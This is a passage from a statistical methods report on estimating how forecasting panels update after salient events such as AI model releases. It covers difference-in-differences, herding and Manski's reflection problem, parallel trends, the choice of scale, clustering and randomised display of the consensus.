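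The term a is a separate constant for each pair of forecaster and question, so it absorbs differences such as one member's consistent pessimism about batteries. The term b is zero before the event and afterwards equals the change on unaffected questions. "Affected" is 1 for affected questions, "after" is 1 for forecasts made after the event, and each is 0 otherwise. D is the difference-in-differences. If every member answers every question both times, the regression gives exactly the 0.8 from the subtraction.

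The regression can easily make the estimate look more precise than it is. Forty members answering ten questions give 400 changes, but these changes are not independent. If there is only one affected question, any other news about it that week also affects D, and recruiting another forty members would not remove that effect.

### What the difference contains

A simple model, which is this report's own illustration, shows how to interpret the 0.8. On an affected question,

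one forecaster's change = λ + m + κ × average change + noise

The evidence effect λ is how much forecasters change their log-odds in response to the event itself. It is zero on unaffected questions, because the event is not evidence about them. The general shift m is movement common to affected and unaffected questions, caused by mood, drift or other news. The social weight κ is how far a forecaster moves for each unit the consensus moves. Noise is specific to one forecaster and one question, and averages out in a large panel.

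The average change depends on the individual changes, which in turn depend on the average. Averaging both sides over the panel gives an equation with the average change on the left and κ times the average change on the right. Solving it gives

- average change on affected questions = (λ + m) / (1 − κ)
- average change on unaffected questions = m / (1 − κ)
- difference-in-differences = λ / (1 − κ)

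The division by 1 − κ represents people responding to one another's responses. Suppose λ + m and κ are both 0.5. Members first move by 0.5, before responding to one another. This moves the consensus by 0.5, so they move another 0.25, then 0.125, and so on towards a total of 1.0. The process settles only if κ is below 1.

Subtracting the change on the unaffected questions removes m but leaves κ. Each row of the following table therefore produces a change of exactly 1.0 on the affected questions and 0.2 on the unaffected ones. The last column gives the forecast of someone who started at 20% and responded only to the event.

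| Social weight κ | Evidence effect λ | General shift m | From 20% on the event alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 36% |
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 27% |
| 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 23% |

In the top row, all members ignore the consensus, while in the third, half of the difference-in-differences comes from members following one another. Both rows fit the averages perfectly, so a larger panel would not help the researcher choose between them.

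The comparison does limit the possible values of λ. If κ is between 0 and 1 and is the same for both sets of questions, λ has the same sign as the difference-in-differences and is no larger in magnitude. In the example, the panel's response to the release itself was therefore between 0 and 0.8. The upper limit fails if forecasters anti-herd, so κ is negative, as Bernhardt and colleagues found that stock analysts do. If κ were −0.25, λ would be 1.0.

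The assumption that κ is the same for both sets matters a good deal. After a model release, newspapers may quote the panel's median on AI but not on batteries. Suppose κ is 0.8 on the affected questions and 0 on the unaffected ones, m is 0.2, and the event has no direct effect. The average changes are again 1.0 and 0.2. The whole difference of 0.8 would come from members amplifying one another's mood.

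Even exact values of λ and κ would not show whether the forecasters were right to move that far, because λ includes any overreaction to salience and κ includes both learning from others and herding. Finding the justified part of either requires a separate estimate of how much the information should have changed the forecasts.

### The reflection problem

Two explanations can fit the same averages because of the reflection problem, which Manski described in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1991), a working paper that became a well-known article in 1993. In his linear model, a person's behaviour depends on the average behaviour of a reference group and on direct influences. The group average is the part due to direct influences divided by one minus the social effect, the same form as above. Manski proved that the social effect cannot be recovered if the direct influences are the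 same for everyone in a reference group. This applies to a panel after a public event, because everyone belongs to the same panel and has seen the same release.

Regressing each member's change on a question on the panel's average change on that question does not help to estimate κ, because the slope is 1 whatever the true value of κ. Members' changes average 1.0 on the affected questions and 0.2 on the unaffected ones, and the panel's average changes are, by definition, the same. Manski warned that a researcher unaware of this problem could wrongly conclude from such an estimate that people follow their group.

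The true value of κ matters because it determines what happens when circumstances change. In Manski's example, a teaching innovation improves how schools turn pupils' earlier abilities into achievement, and anyone who misjudges how pupils influence one another will predict the wrong gain. If the panel stopped showing members the consensus, the next event like this one would still move forecasts on the affected questions by 1.0 if κ is 0, but by only 0.5 if κ is 0.5.

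Frequent surveys do not necessarily distinguish herding from updating, even though a forecaster can only follow a consensus that already exists. If the organisers survey the panel every week after the release, the difference-in-differences might be 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75. These values would arise if λ were 0.4 and members responded to the previous week's consensus with κ at 0.5. They would also arise if nobody looked at the consensus, half of the members who had not yet read the technical report read it each week, and each moved by 0.8 after reading it. Manski accepted that timing can help, but only if the researcher knows how quickly people influence one another, and he found that empirical studies typically had no evidence on this.

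The prospects are better when the event affects some members directly and others not. Manski showed that the social effect can be recovered if people's reference groups and the direct influences on them are related, but only moderately. Imagine two panels that are alike except that a fifth of panel A and four fifths of panel B tested the model before its release. Only the testers learned anything directly, and there was no general shift. The results might be

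| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Average change, whole panel | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Average change, testers | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Average change, other members | 0.08 | 0.32 |

Testers moved by 0.4 more than their colleagues in both panels, so λ is 0.4. Members who had not tested the model moved by 0.24 more in panel B, where the consensus moved by 0.48 more, so κ is 0.5.

This calculation relies on strong assumptions. Testers might be more excitable, and members of panel A might see panel B's forecasts. Members of panel B might also change their forecasts because they know many of them are testers, without looking at anyone's forecast. Manski distinguishes between responding to what a group does and to what kind of people are in it, and shows that data on behaviour often fit both explanations equally well.

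He concluded that evidence from behaviour alone is too weak, and that researchers also need experiments and people's own accounts of their reasons. Panel organisers can easily ask members whether they looked at the consensus, which is useful because nobody can follow an average they don't know. They can separate λ from κ more reliably by showing the consensus to a random part of the panel and hiding it from the rest.

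### When forecasts on unaffected questions move

A change of 0.2 on the unaffected questions shows that something other than the event's evidence moved the panel. Members may have been in a more optimistic mood or read other news that week, such as an interest-rate cut that would help technology companies generally. The unaffected questions don't distinguish these explanations. If κ is above zero, the change is also larger than the original shift.

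Mood can have remarkably wide effects. Tversky and Johnson (1981), in *Affect and the Perception of Risk*, gave people a newspaper-style account of one person's death and later asked them, in an apparently unrelated questionnaire, how common various causes of death were. The stories were graphic but contained almost no information about how common anything was. The researchers considered three ways in which a story could raise the estimates:

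- local: only for the cause of death in the story
- gradient: also for similar causes, so that a story about leukaemia would raise estimates for stomach cancer but not for aeroplane accidents
- global: for all causes alike

In the first two studies, readers thought all causes of death were about 40% more common than a control group did. The third study added bankruptcy and divorce and found the same global effect, with no sign of a local or gradient one. A sad story with no mention of death or risk produced almost the same results.

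This is fairly encouraging for the design, because a global shift affects both sets of questions and the subtraction removes it. A gradient would be more troublesome. If excitement about a new model raised forecasts most on questions about AI, somewhat on robotics and hardly at all on batteries, part of that increase would remain in the difference-in-differences. Tversky and Johnson found no gradient, which is reassuring, but a short, depressing story about a stranger may not affect people the way a product release does when experts have been discussing it for months.

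Bourveau and Law (2021), in *Do Disruptive Life Events Affect How Analysts Assess Risk?*, studied stock analysts whose offices were in US states hit by hurricanes between 1996 and 2009. After a hurricane, these analysts temporarily became less optimistic than other analysts about companies that the hurricane had not affected. This study compares different people's forecasts on unaffected companies, while the panel design compares different questions answered by the same people. Both look for changes in forecasts that the event's relevance to the question can't explain. *Terrorist Attacks, Analyst Sentiment, and Earnings Forecasts* reports that analysts close to a terrorist attack or mass shooting were more pessimistic than the consensus, and again around the first and second anniversaries. Mood is a more plausible explanation than information for the pessimism around anniversaries, since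 an anniversary provides little new information about company profits.

A shift across all questions can still improve forecasts. *What Drives Beliefs about Climate Risks* (2023) reports that analysts who experienced a weather shock for the first time became more pessimistic about companies far from it, and more accurate, compared with analysts who had not yet experienced one. They may have been too optimistic before, or they may have learned something from the shock about weather risk in general, in which case the distant companies were affected too. Analysts with a strong record became more pessimistic and accurate only about companies with high physical climate risks, while the others became more pessimistic about all companies. Changes on unaffected questions therefore shouldn't be counted as mistakes until the outcomes are known, and they may be more common among weaker forecasters.

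### When they do not move

A panel may have herded even if its forecasts on the unaffected questions don't change. For example, it could herd after every model release without ever changing its forecasts about batteries. Herding only amplifies changes that have another cause, so when m is zero, the average change on unaffected questions is zero whether κ is 0 or 0.9. On the affected questions, a λ of 0.4 and a κ of 0.5 would still produce a change of 0.8, half of it from members following one another.

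An average change of zero on the unaffected questions doesn't prove that there was no general shift, because opposing influences may cancel out. A good mood might raise every forecast by 0.2 while news of a trade dispute lowers only the battery forecasts by 0.2. The battery forecasts would then show no average change, even though the mood still inflated the AI forecasts by 0.2. Penning de Vries and Groenwold make this point about negative controls in medicine.

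They also warn against treating a statistically insignificant result as zero. A small bias in the control may accompany a large bias in the outcome of interest, so even a study with plenty of data can miss a bias that matters. Suppose AI forecasts are five times as sensitive to the panel's mood as battery forecasts. An undetected shift of 0.05 on the battery questions would then mean a shift of 0.25 on the AI questions, nearly a third of the 0.8 in the example. The organisers should therefore report the range of shifts that their data can't rule out on the unaffected questions.

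### Parallel trends

The subtraction removes the general shift only if the shift is the same on both sets of questions. Economists call this the parallel-trends assumption. It usually means that, without the event, the average change would have been the same on affected and unaffected questions. Nobody can check this directly, because nobody can observe the forecasts the panel would have made if the company had not released the model.

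The requirement for a forecasting panel is slightly stronger than this usual form, because the event itself can change forecasters' mood. Everything except the response to the event's evidence, including any excitement the event causes, has to move both sets equally. If excitement adds 0.3 to the AI forecasts and 0.1 to the battery forecasts, the difference-in-differences includes the extra 0.2, which looks like a response to evidence. Penning de Vries and Groenwold call this kind of requirement "bias equivalence" and consider it restrictive and probably unrealistic.

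The passage of time can also break parallel trends. Suppose an affected question closes in one year and an unaffected question in five, and the panel puts both at 20%. If the event being forecast is equally likely to happen in any month and three months pass without it, the forecasts should fall to about 15% and 19%. In log-odds these are changes of −0.32 and −0.06, so the difference-in-differences is −0.26, even though nothing salient has happened. Comparing questions with the same closing date would largely avoid this problem.

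### The choice of scale

Whether two changes are equal depends on how the researcher measures them. If the forecast on the affected question rises from 2% to 4% and the forecast on the unaffected one rises from 50% to 52%, both rise by two percentage points, so the difference-in-differences is zero. In log-odds, the rises are 0.71 and 0.08, so the difference-in-differences is 0.63, equivalent to almost doubling the odds.

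The choice of scale can reverse the sign of the difference between the two changes. Suppose the forecast on the affected question rises from 50% to 60% and the forecast on the unaffected question rises from 5% to 10%. The forecast on the affected question rose more in percentage points (10 against 5) but less in log-odds (0.41 against 0.75).

Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, worked out when the choice doesn't matter. Parallel trends holds on every scale that preserves the order of the values only if the whole distribution of values would have shifted in the same way in both groups. For forecasts, this means that without the event the share below 10% would have changed by the same amount in both sets, and so would the share below 20% and below every other level. They show that this happens essentially only in three situations:

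- Which questions the event affects is as good as random, so the two sets have the same distribution of forecasts.
- Neither distribution would have changed without the event.
- Each set is a mixture of forecasts of the first kind and forecasts of the second kind, in the same proportions.

A panel is unlikely to meet any of these conditions exactly. Model releases don't affect questions at random, and forecasts drift even in quiet months. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a review of recent econometrics, also describes sensitivity to scale as typical, and notes that it is often unclear why the assumption should hold on the scale a researcher has chosen.

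Roth and Sant'Anna suggest a test that can show when parallel trends doesn't hold on every scale. The researcher takes the distribution of affected forecasts before the event and adds the change in the distribution of unaffected forecasts. If parallel trends holds on every scale, the result is the distribution that the affected forecasts would have had without the event. For example, 15% of the affected forecasts might lie below 10% before the event, while the share of unaffected forecasts below that level falls from 40% to 15%. The implied share of affected forecasts below 10% without the event is then −10%, which is impossible. When Roth and Sant'Anna applied the test to US minimum wages from 2007 to 2015, the implied number of workers earning about $5–7 an hour was negative. Starting from 2010 instead, they found no significant violation. Data can pass the test even if the choice of scale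 affects the conclusion.

A researcher can instead use subject knowledge to defend a particular scale. Bayes' rule justifies log-odds for the event's evidence, but parallel trends is an assumption about the general shift, and the rule doesn't determine how a good mood affects a forecast of 2% compared with one of 50%. Tversky and Johnson's results give some support to log-odds for rare events. Raising every small probability by 40% adds roughly the same amount to each in log-odds, about 0.34, but very different numbers of percentage points. However, their subjects were estimating how often things happen, and the pattern may be different for forecasts near 50%.

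Log-odds also give a lot of influence to very low and very high forecasts. A member who writes 1% in May and 2% in June adds a change of 0.70, although she may only have rounded differently. Forecasts of 0% and 100% have no finite log-odds, so the researcher has to replace them. A rise from 0% to 2% counts as 1.40 if she replaces the 0% with 0.5%, and as 3.01 if she replaces it with 0.1%. She should choose the replacement values before seeing the results and check whether other reasonable values change them. The choice of scale matters less when affected and unaffected questions have similar starting forecasts, because equal changes on one scale are then roughly equal on the others.

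### Using earlier surveys to set limits

Surveys from before the event show whether forecasts on the two sets of questions used to move together. Researchers often test for a difference in these earlier trends and assume parallel trends if they find none. This is weaker support than it seems, because parallel movement before an event is neither necessary nor sufficient for parallel movement afterwards, as Roth and Sant'Anna point out. The earlier trends may also look equally parallel on several scales, even though the assumption later fails on one of them. With few surveys, the test can easily miss a difference that would matter.

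Rambachan and Roth (2022), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, propose using the earlier surveys to limit how wrong the assumption could be. They write the estimate as the true effect plus the difference in trends that would have occurred without the event. The researcher can't observe that difference after the event, but she can assume it is no more than some multiple of the largest difference in trends between consecutive surveys before the event.

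Suppose the panel answered in January and April, the company released its model in May, and the panel answered again in July. Between January and April, forecasts on the affected questions rose by 0.1 more than forecasts on the unaffected ones. Between April and July, they rose by 0.8 more. If the gap between the two groups would have changed by at most 0.1 from April to July without the release, the release's effect is between 0.7 and 0.9. If the gap could have changed by up to 0.2, twice as much as before, the effect is between 0.6 and 1.0. The range includes zero only if the gap could have changed by at least 0.8, eight times as much as before, and reporting that multiple lets readers judge how fragile the result is.

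Another option is to assume that the earlier trend continued roughly smoothly. This suits a slow change, such as experts gradually becoming more optimistic about AI. If forecasts on the affected questions would have risen by exactly another 0.1 relative to the unaffected ones without the event, the effect is 0.7. If that rise could have differed by 0.05 in either direction, the effect is between 0.65 and 0.75. A researcher who knows only the direction of the bias can still bound the effect. For instance, if excitement could only have pushed the AI forecasts up by more than the others, the effect is at most 0.8.

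These ranges treat the earlier difference of 0.1 as known exactly. Rambachan and Roth also provide confidence intervals that allow for sampling error, which would widen the ranges, perhaps a lot with only a few questions. They suggest a multiple of one as a natural benchmark when there are similar numbers of surveys before and after the event. That multiple may be too small for a study of salient events, because changes during a quiet spring are a poor guide to how much excitement a famous release can cause. Surveys from around earlier releases would be a better guide, if the organisers have them.

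The limits also apply to λ/(1 − κ) rather than to λ itself, because adding earlier surveys does not remove the social weight κ. If the difference-in-differences is between 0.7 and 0.9 after allowing for unequal trends, and κ is between 0 and 0.5, the evidence effect λ is between 0.35 and 0.9. On a question that started at 20%, the event alone would then have moved forecasters to between 26% and 38%.

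## Choosing the event, the moment and the questions

The comparison needs an event that happened at a known time and involved something the panel did not already expect. The date of a model release is usually public, but finding out how much of the release was news to the forecasters is harder.

### Expected and surprising events

A careful forecast already allows for the chance that an event will happen. Suppose panel members would put 30% on a milestone if a company releases a strong model this spring, and 10% if it doesn't. A member who gives the release a 50% chance should now forecast 20%, halfway between the two. If the model is released, she moves to 30%, a change of 0.54 in log-odds. A member who gives the release a 90% chance should already forecast 28%, so the same release moves her by only 0.10. If the company had released nothing, this second member would have dropped to 10%,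 a change of −1.25.

A small change after a release doesn't show that forecasters thought the release unimportant, since they may have allowed for it months earlier. A large change after a release that everybody expected is more suspicious, because either the earlier forecasts didn't reflect what forecasters expected or the forecasters moved too far. Organisers can tell how strongly forecasters expected a release only if they asked them beforehand how likely it was.

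Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández (2020), in *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design*, consider it crucial that the event be unexpected, because people who expect it may change their answers before it happens. Bertoli, Jakli and Pascoe (2026), in *Analyzing the impact of events through surveys*, reply that few events are wholly expected or wholly unexpected. People know the date of a court ruling or a political debate in advance, but not its result. Similarly, for many model releases, people can guess the launch date but not the test scores.

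Bertoli and colleagues advise researchers to state what they are comparing the event with. Researchers could compare it with a world in which the company postponed the launch the night before. That world would have had the same rumours and waiting, so they don't bias the comparison, and the estimate covers only what people learned on the day. Researchers could also use a world in which the company never planned the model. That comparison needs forecasts from before anyone expected the launch, and more unrelated news will have arrived since then.

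### Leaks and reactions

If news of an event leaks, the "before" forecasts already reflect some of it. Suppose a release contains evidence worth 0.8 in log-odds, but a quarter of the panel tested the model under embargo and had already moved by 0.8 when the organisers ran the first survey. The panel's starting average was then 0.2 too high, and the measured change is 0.6, even if no member influenced another. Bertoli and colleagues give the example of a politician who expects a scandal and tries to limit the damage before the story breaks. They suggest ending the first survey a week or more before a scheduled event, and searching news reports and social media for signs that people knew. Forecasts that were already rising before the event may also indicate a leak, but they could be rising for other reasons.

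A company may choose its release date because of something else that affects forecasts. If it brings a launch forward to answer a rival's, a survey taken a month later can't separate the effects of the two releases. Muñoz and colleagues have a similar worry about newspapers that hold back a scandal until another story dominates the news.

They also point out that an event sets off reactions, so a survey measures the combined effect of both. After a terrorist attack, the reactions include government statements and the opposition's response to them. After a model release, well-known researchers publish their opinions within hours. A panel member who reads those opinions is being influenced by other forecasters, even if the organisers have hidden the panel's own consensus from her. A survey the day after the release picks up less of this influence than one a month later, but it will miss members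 who need a fortnight to work through the technical report.

### Rating relevance before seeing the forecasts

A researcher who decides which questions the event bears on after looking at the forecasts will be tempted to label the ones that moved as "affected". Suppose a panel answers twenty questions twice, nothing relevant happens in between, and the changes are random with a typical size of 0.3. If she labels the ten questions with the largest increases as affected, the difference-in-differences will be about 0.46 on average, even though there is no effect.

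The researcher can avoid this by giving the questions and a description of the event to several raters who know the subject but haven't seen the panel's forecasts. Each rater scores how much the event bears on each question, from 0 for not at all to 1 for as much as on the most relevant question in the set, and records whether it makes the outcome more or less likely. A strong model from one company might make "an AI system will win this mathematics contest" more likely and "a rival company will lead the rankings in December" less likely. If the analysis counts both questions only as affected, the changes may cancel out. Before the analysis, the researcher should set the cut-off between affected and unaffected questions and a rule for questions on which the raters disagree.

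### Matching the questions

Besides matching the questions on closing date and starting probability, the researcher should look at how much forecasts on each question moved in the past. If forecasts on the affected questions typically change by 0.3 a quarter and those on the unaffected questions by 0.05, a gap of 0.3 between the two groups is not unusual.

For the same reason, a question that nobody ever revises is useless as an unaffected question, because its forecasts won't move even when the panel's mood changes. Muñoz and colleagues recommend outcomes as close as possible to the one under study, affected by the same outside influences but not by the event itself. This makes it hard to choose a topic, since the mood and news that affect AI forecasts probably affect robotics forecasts more than battery forecasts, but a new AI model is also more likely to be evidence about robotics.

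The form of a question matters too. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, studied 2,005 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast mainly for reputation points. They classified 775 as fixed-date questions, such as whether a party would control the US Senate after an election. Another 798 were open-date questions, where the event could happen at any time before a deadline, such as whether Ukraine would cut the land route to Crimea before 2024. The two kinds covered very different topics:

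| Topic | Share of predictions on fixed-date questions | Share of predictions on open-date questions |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | 25.3% | 2.8% |
| Russia | 1.0% | 10.3% |
| Health and pandemics | 2.5% | 11.9% |
| Technology | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| AI | 2.0% | 3.0% |

Metaculus users also choose which questions to answer, so the two kinds of question may attract different people. To account for this, Hoga and Lehmann compared each forecaster's answers on one kind with their answers on the other, for 202 people who had each forecast at least 40 questions of both kinds. They also weighted the forecasts so that both kinds had a similar mix of topics.

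They found that forecasts were too high on open-date questions. Events given a 25% chance happened 23.2% of the time on fixed-date questions and 17.1% of the time on open-date ones. The slope of the line relating event frequency to forecasts was lower for open-date questions, by 0.095 in the raw data, 0.131 when each forecaster was compared with herself, and 0.129 when the topics were also weighted. Differences in who answered therefore seem to have affected the gap more than differences in topic, but neither explains it.

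Hoga and Lehmann attribute the overly high forecasts to impatience. Metaculus awards points soon after the outcome is known, and on an open-date question a "yes" can arrive early while a "no" has to wait for the deadline. Anyone who prefers earlier points therefore gains by leaning towards "yes". Hoga and Lehmann doubt that an ordinary bias is responsible, because forecasts were too low on a small set of questions asking whether something would *not* happen. But someone who simply overrates the chance of dramatic events would also give too low a probability that they won't happen, so this evidence doesn't rule out a bias.

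This distortion may differ between the two surveys, in which case comparing them would not remove it. In Hoga and Lehmann's simplest model, which scores forecasts by their squared error, the exaggeration grows with the chance of an early "yes", and an AI model release can raise that chance. Suppose a forecaster values an early reward 1.5 times as much as a late one. Before the release, she believes a milestone has a 20% chance, including 5% that it comes early. Afterwards, she believes it has a 40% chance, including 20% that it comes early. She would report 22% and then 45%, a change of 1.09 in log-odds instead of 0.98. Most questions about AI milestones have open dates. Elections and official statistics would be convenient unaffected questions, but they have fixed dates, so it is safer to compare AI milestones with other open-date questions.

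### When evidence reaches the unaffected questions

Raters will sometimes judge a question unaffected when the event does say something about it. If an unaffected question receives a share s of the evidence that an affected question receives, and the social weight κ is the same for both, then

difference-in-differences = (1 − s) × λ / (1 − κ)

where λ is the evidence effect on the affected question. The following table keeps the change on the affected questions at 1.0, of which 0.8 comes from the evidence and 0.2 from the general shift.

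| Share of the evidence reaching unaffected questions | Change on unaffected questions | Difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| −0.25 | 0 | 1.0 |

With a share of 0.25, the researcher underestimates the response to the event by a quarter. She also overestimates the general shift, because she attributes the whole 0.4 shift on the unaffected questions to mood, when half of it is a reasonable response to evidence. In the last row, the event is weak evidence *against* the outcomes that the unaffected questions ask about, which cancels the effect of the panel's good mood. Forecasts on those questions don't move, so the questions look ideal, but her estimate of the response to the event is too high.

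If the event bears at least slightly on every question, the raters' scores can replace the division into two sets. The researcher regresses each question's average change on its relevance score:

average change = general shift + D × relevance

For example, if forecasts rise by 0.92 on a question with a relevance of 0.9 and by 0.36 on one with a relevance of 0.2, then D is 0.8 and the general shift is 0.2. Subtracting one change from the other would give 0.56. This method assumes that a question with twice the score receives twice the evidence, which is hard for raters to achieve. Random errors in the scores also flatten the line. If a quarter of the variation in the scores is error, D will come out at about 0.6 instead of 0.8, so it helps to average the scores of several raters.

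### Early and late respondents

When an event happens while a survey is running, researchers can compare the people who answered before it with those who answered after it. Muñoz and colleagues call this the "unexpected event during survey" design. One advantage is that both groups get the same questionnaire from the same organisers. The comparison is valid if the timing of people's answers is unrelated to what they would have said, and if nothing other than the event changed the answers between the two periods.

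Muñoz and colleagues use the example of the attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo* on 7 January 2015, during the French part of the European Social Survey. People who answered after the attack were 0.88 points more satisfied with the government on a scale from 0 to 10. But they were also younger, more educated, harder to reach and less likely to support the governing party. Muñoz and colleagues therefore kept only interviews within 20 days of the attack, which made the groups more alike but reduced the sample from 1,867 people to 310. After they adjusted for the remaining differences, including region, the estimate was 1.07 points.

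Late respondents often differ from early ones. In 18 of the 21 countries in that survey, people who took more attempts to contact were interviewed significantly later. A forecasting panel that emails its members a link and gives them a month to reply would probably have the same problem. Suppose researchers at AI companies put 40% on a milestone and academics put 20%. If company researchers make up 30% of the replies before a release and 70% of those after it, the average rises from 26% to 34% without anyone changing their mind. Questions the release doesn't affect, such as ones about batteries, won't correct for this if the two groups agree on them but disagree about AI.

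Organisers can choose at random when to invite each member, but Bertoli and colleagues show that people who would answer in one week and not in another can still bias the comparison. Company researchers, for instance, might be too busy to reply in the week of their own launch. Setting quotas so that each period has the same share of company researchers can increase the bias if the ones who reply in a busy week are unusual.

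Surveying the same people twice keeps differences between respondents out of the comparison, but the first survey may influence answers to the second. Panel members may repeat their earlier answers to seem consistent, especially if the surveys are close together, which would make the event's effect look smaller than it was. The first survey may also prompt them to think about a question they hadn't considered before. Organisers could leave a random part of the panel out of the first survey and check whether those members answer the second one differently from the rest.

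### Natural disasters and economic forecasts

Even when the same people answer both times, an event can change how carefully they forecast. Temple University's *Climatic Disasters and Distracted Analysts* describes a study of 22 major US disasters by Mao and colleagues. For three months, analysts in the affected areas made less accurate earnings forecasts, but no fewer of them, because they restated old predictions, which Mao and colleagues attribute to distraction. If panel members are preoccupied with a new AI model, they may repeat their old battery forecasts without thinking, and the lack of change would not be evidence about their mood.

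Disasters can also make forecasters pay more attention. In the working paper *Expectation Formation Following Large Unexpected Shocks*, Baker, McElroy and Sheng (2017) matched natural disasters to forecasts from Consensus Economics, a company that surveys banks, firms and research groups every month. They had average forecasts for 54 countries from 1989, and individual forecasts by 296 institutions for the G7 countries up to 2014.

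Their list of disasters had over 15,000 entries. Without a filter, nearly every country would have had a disaster in nearly every period, so they kept only those that killed more than 0.00001% of the population (about 30 people in the US), did more than $10 million of damage, or affected more than 50,000 people. A $10 million storm matters little to the US economy, and some storms are forecast days ahead, so they also weighted disasters by how much newspaper coverage of the country rose in the 15 days after the event compared with the 15 days before. Coverage should rise little after an event that was expected or hardly mattered. If a disaster struck after that month's survey, they assigned it to the next month.

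Baker and colleagues then related the error of the average forecast to its latest revision. In ordinary months, average forecasts of the next year's growth moved in the right direction but not far enough, which suggests that some forecasters had not taken in the news. This sluggishness fell significantly after a disaster. The regression controlled for differences between countries and periods, so forecasts for countries without a disaster served roughly as the unaffected questions.

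Disagreement among forecasters also fell after disasters, and accuracy rose. Baker and colleagues explain the fall in disagreement without herding, though an observer might mistake it for herding. They divide forecasters into attentive ones, who revise every month, and inattentive ones, who revise only occasionally. A disaster is too conspicuous to ignore, so most of the inattentive forecasters replace their outdated forecasts at the same time, which brings most of them closer to the average. Attentive forecasters tended to move away from the previous consensus. In the model, disasters make them less certain, so they rely on their own earlier forecasts.

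Forecasts can converge after an event even if no forecaster looks at anyone else's. For example, four attentive forecasters might expect growth of 2%, while three inattentive ones still have old forecasts of 3% and another three have old forecasts of 1%, so the average is 2%. If a disaster then lowers the sensible forecast to 1.8% and all ten adopt it, their disagreement vanishes. The inattentive forecasters have moved towards the old consensus and the attentive ones away from it, although all ten responded only to the news.

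The study shows that forecasters can converge after a salient event for reasons other than imitation, but it doesn't rule out herding among real forecasters. Someone who has ignored a country for six months could catch up by copying the latest average, and if that average is well informed, his accuracy would improve too.

Inattention also complicates comparing affected and unaffected questions. Suppose a member last thought about AI in January. News between then and May justified raising her forecast by 0.5, and a release in May justified another 0.3. If the release prompts her to update, she moves by 0.8, and the researcher attributes all of it to the release. Comparing this change with the change in her battery forecasts won't remove the extra 0.5 if those months were uneventful for batteries. A survey shortly before the release would help, provided that members reconsider their forecasts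 instead of just resubmitting them. Organisers can also ask members when they last thought seriously about the question.

### One event and a few questions

A large panel can't make up for a small number of questions, because everyone who answers a question hears the same news about it. Suppose this gives their changes a shared error on each question that is typically 0.3 in size, while each forecaster's own noise is typically 0.6. The table shows the standard error of the difference-in-differences, which is how far the estimate typically is from the truth.

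| Questions in each set | Forecasters | Correct standard error | If every answer counts as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 400 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 40 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 400 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 40 | 40 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

Using ten times as many questions cuts the standard error by two thirds, far more than using ten times as many forecasters does. With one question in each set, an estimate of 0.8 is less than two standard errors from zero, but a researcher who treated the answers of 400 forecasters as independent would think it was about seventeen standard errors from zero.

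The remedy is to cluster by question, which means calculating a standard error that allows for correlation among all the answers to the same question. If the same news would affect the answers to several questions, such as five on AI and mathematics, those questions should form a single cluster. The usual formulas tend to understate the error when there are few clusters. An alternative is to shuffle the labels "affected" and "unaffected" among the questions in every possible way and count how often the difference is at least as large as the observed one. With three questions of each kind, there are only 20 arrangements, compared with 252 for five of each, so even the most extreme result would come up by chance one time in 20. Shuffling makes sense only if the questions are similar enough that any of them could have had either label.

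Hoga and Lehmann had about 215,000 predictions but at most 1,573 outcomes to compare them with. Their result held when they repeated the analysis with only one forecast per person on each question. That check accounts for people who forecast the same question many times, but not for different people forecasting the same question. Combining the 202 forecasters as if each were a separate study probably makes the result look more certain than it is.

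Another check is to pick placebo dates, on which nothing notable happened, and repeat the whole calculation as if the event had happened then. If a panel has 12 quiet quarters and none of them produced a difference as large as 0.8, the real quarter ranks first of 13, which would happen by chance about 8% of the time. When there is only one survey, Muñoz and colleagues suggest splitting the people who answered before the event at their median response date and checking that the two halves agree. They also suggest looking at the same calendar date in another year, in case the season explains the change. Only 6 of the 44 published studies they reviewed tried placebo dates within the period before the event, and 13 tested outcomes that the event should not have affected.

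None of this removes an influence that reached all the affected questions, and only those, at the same time as the event. If other AI news in an average quarter moves all the AI forecasts together by 0.2, a study of one release can't have a standard error below 0.2, however many questions it includes. Studying four releases at separate times would lower that limit to 0.1. The organisers should choose the releases by a rule set in advance, so that they don't study only those after which forecasts jumped.

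## Showing or hiding other people's forecasts

Organisers can estimate the social weight κ by controlling who sees the consensus. They randomly assign panel members to a visible arm, which sees the consensus, or a hidden arm, which doesn't. Both arms answer the same affected and unaffected questions before and after the event.

### The triple difference

Suppose the visible arm's forecasts change by the same amounts as in the earlier example, and the hidden arm's change by half as much:

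| | Affected questions | Unaffected questions | Difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible arm | +1.0 | +0.2 | 0.8 |
| Hidden arm | +0.5 | +0.1 | 0.4 |

Members of the hidden arm can't respond to a consensus they don't see, so their difference-in-differences is the evidence effect λ, which is 0.4. In the visible arm it is λ/(1 − κ), as in the model above. Comparing the two gives

κ = 1 − hidden arm's difference / visible arm's difference = 1 − 0.4/0.8 = 0.5

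The triple difference, also 0.4 here, is the visible arm's difference-in-differences minus the hidden arm's. It is the part of the visible arm's response that comes from members responding to one another. On a question that started at 20%, the release alone would have moved forecasters to 27%, but those who could see the consensus went to 36%.

In this example the affected questions would have been enough, since 1 − 0.5/1.0 is also 0.5. The unaffected questions correct for other effects of the display. For example, watching a chart of rising AI forecasts might make members more optimistic about everything. If this added 0.3 to the visible arm's change on every question, the changes on the affected questions would be 1.3 and 0.5, which alone would give a κ of 0.62. The difference-in-differences would still be 0.8, and κ would still be 0.5.

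Other news that is relevant only to the affected questions also leaves the estimate of κ unchanged. Suppose a rival company's model release in the same week adds 0.1 to the evidence effect in both arms. The differences become 1.0 and 0.5, so κ is still 0.5, although the researcher would attribute too much of the change to the first release.

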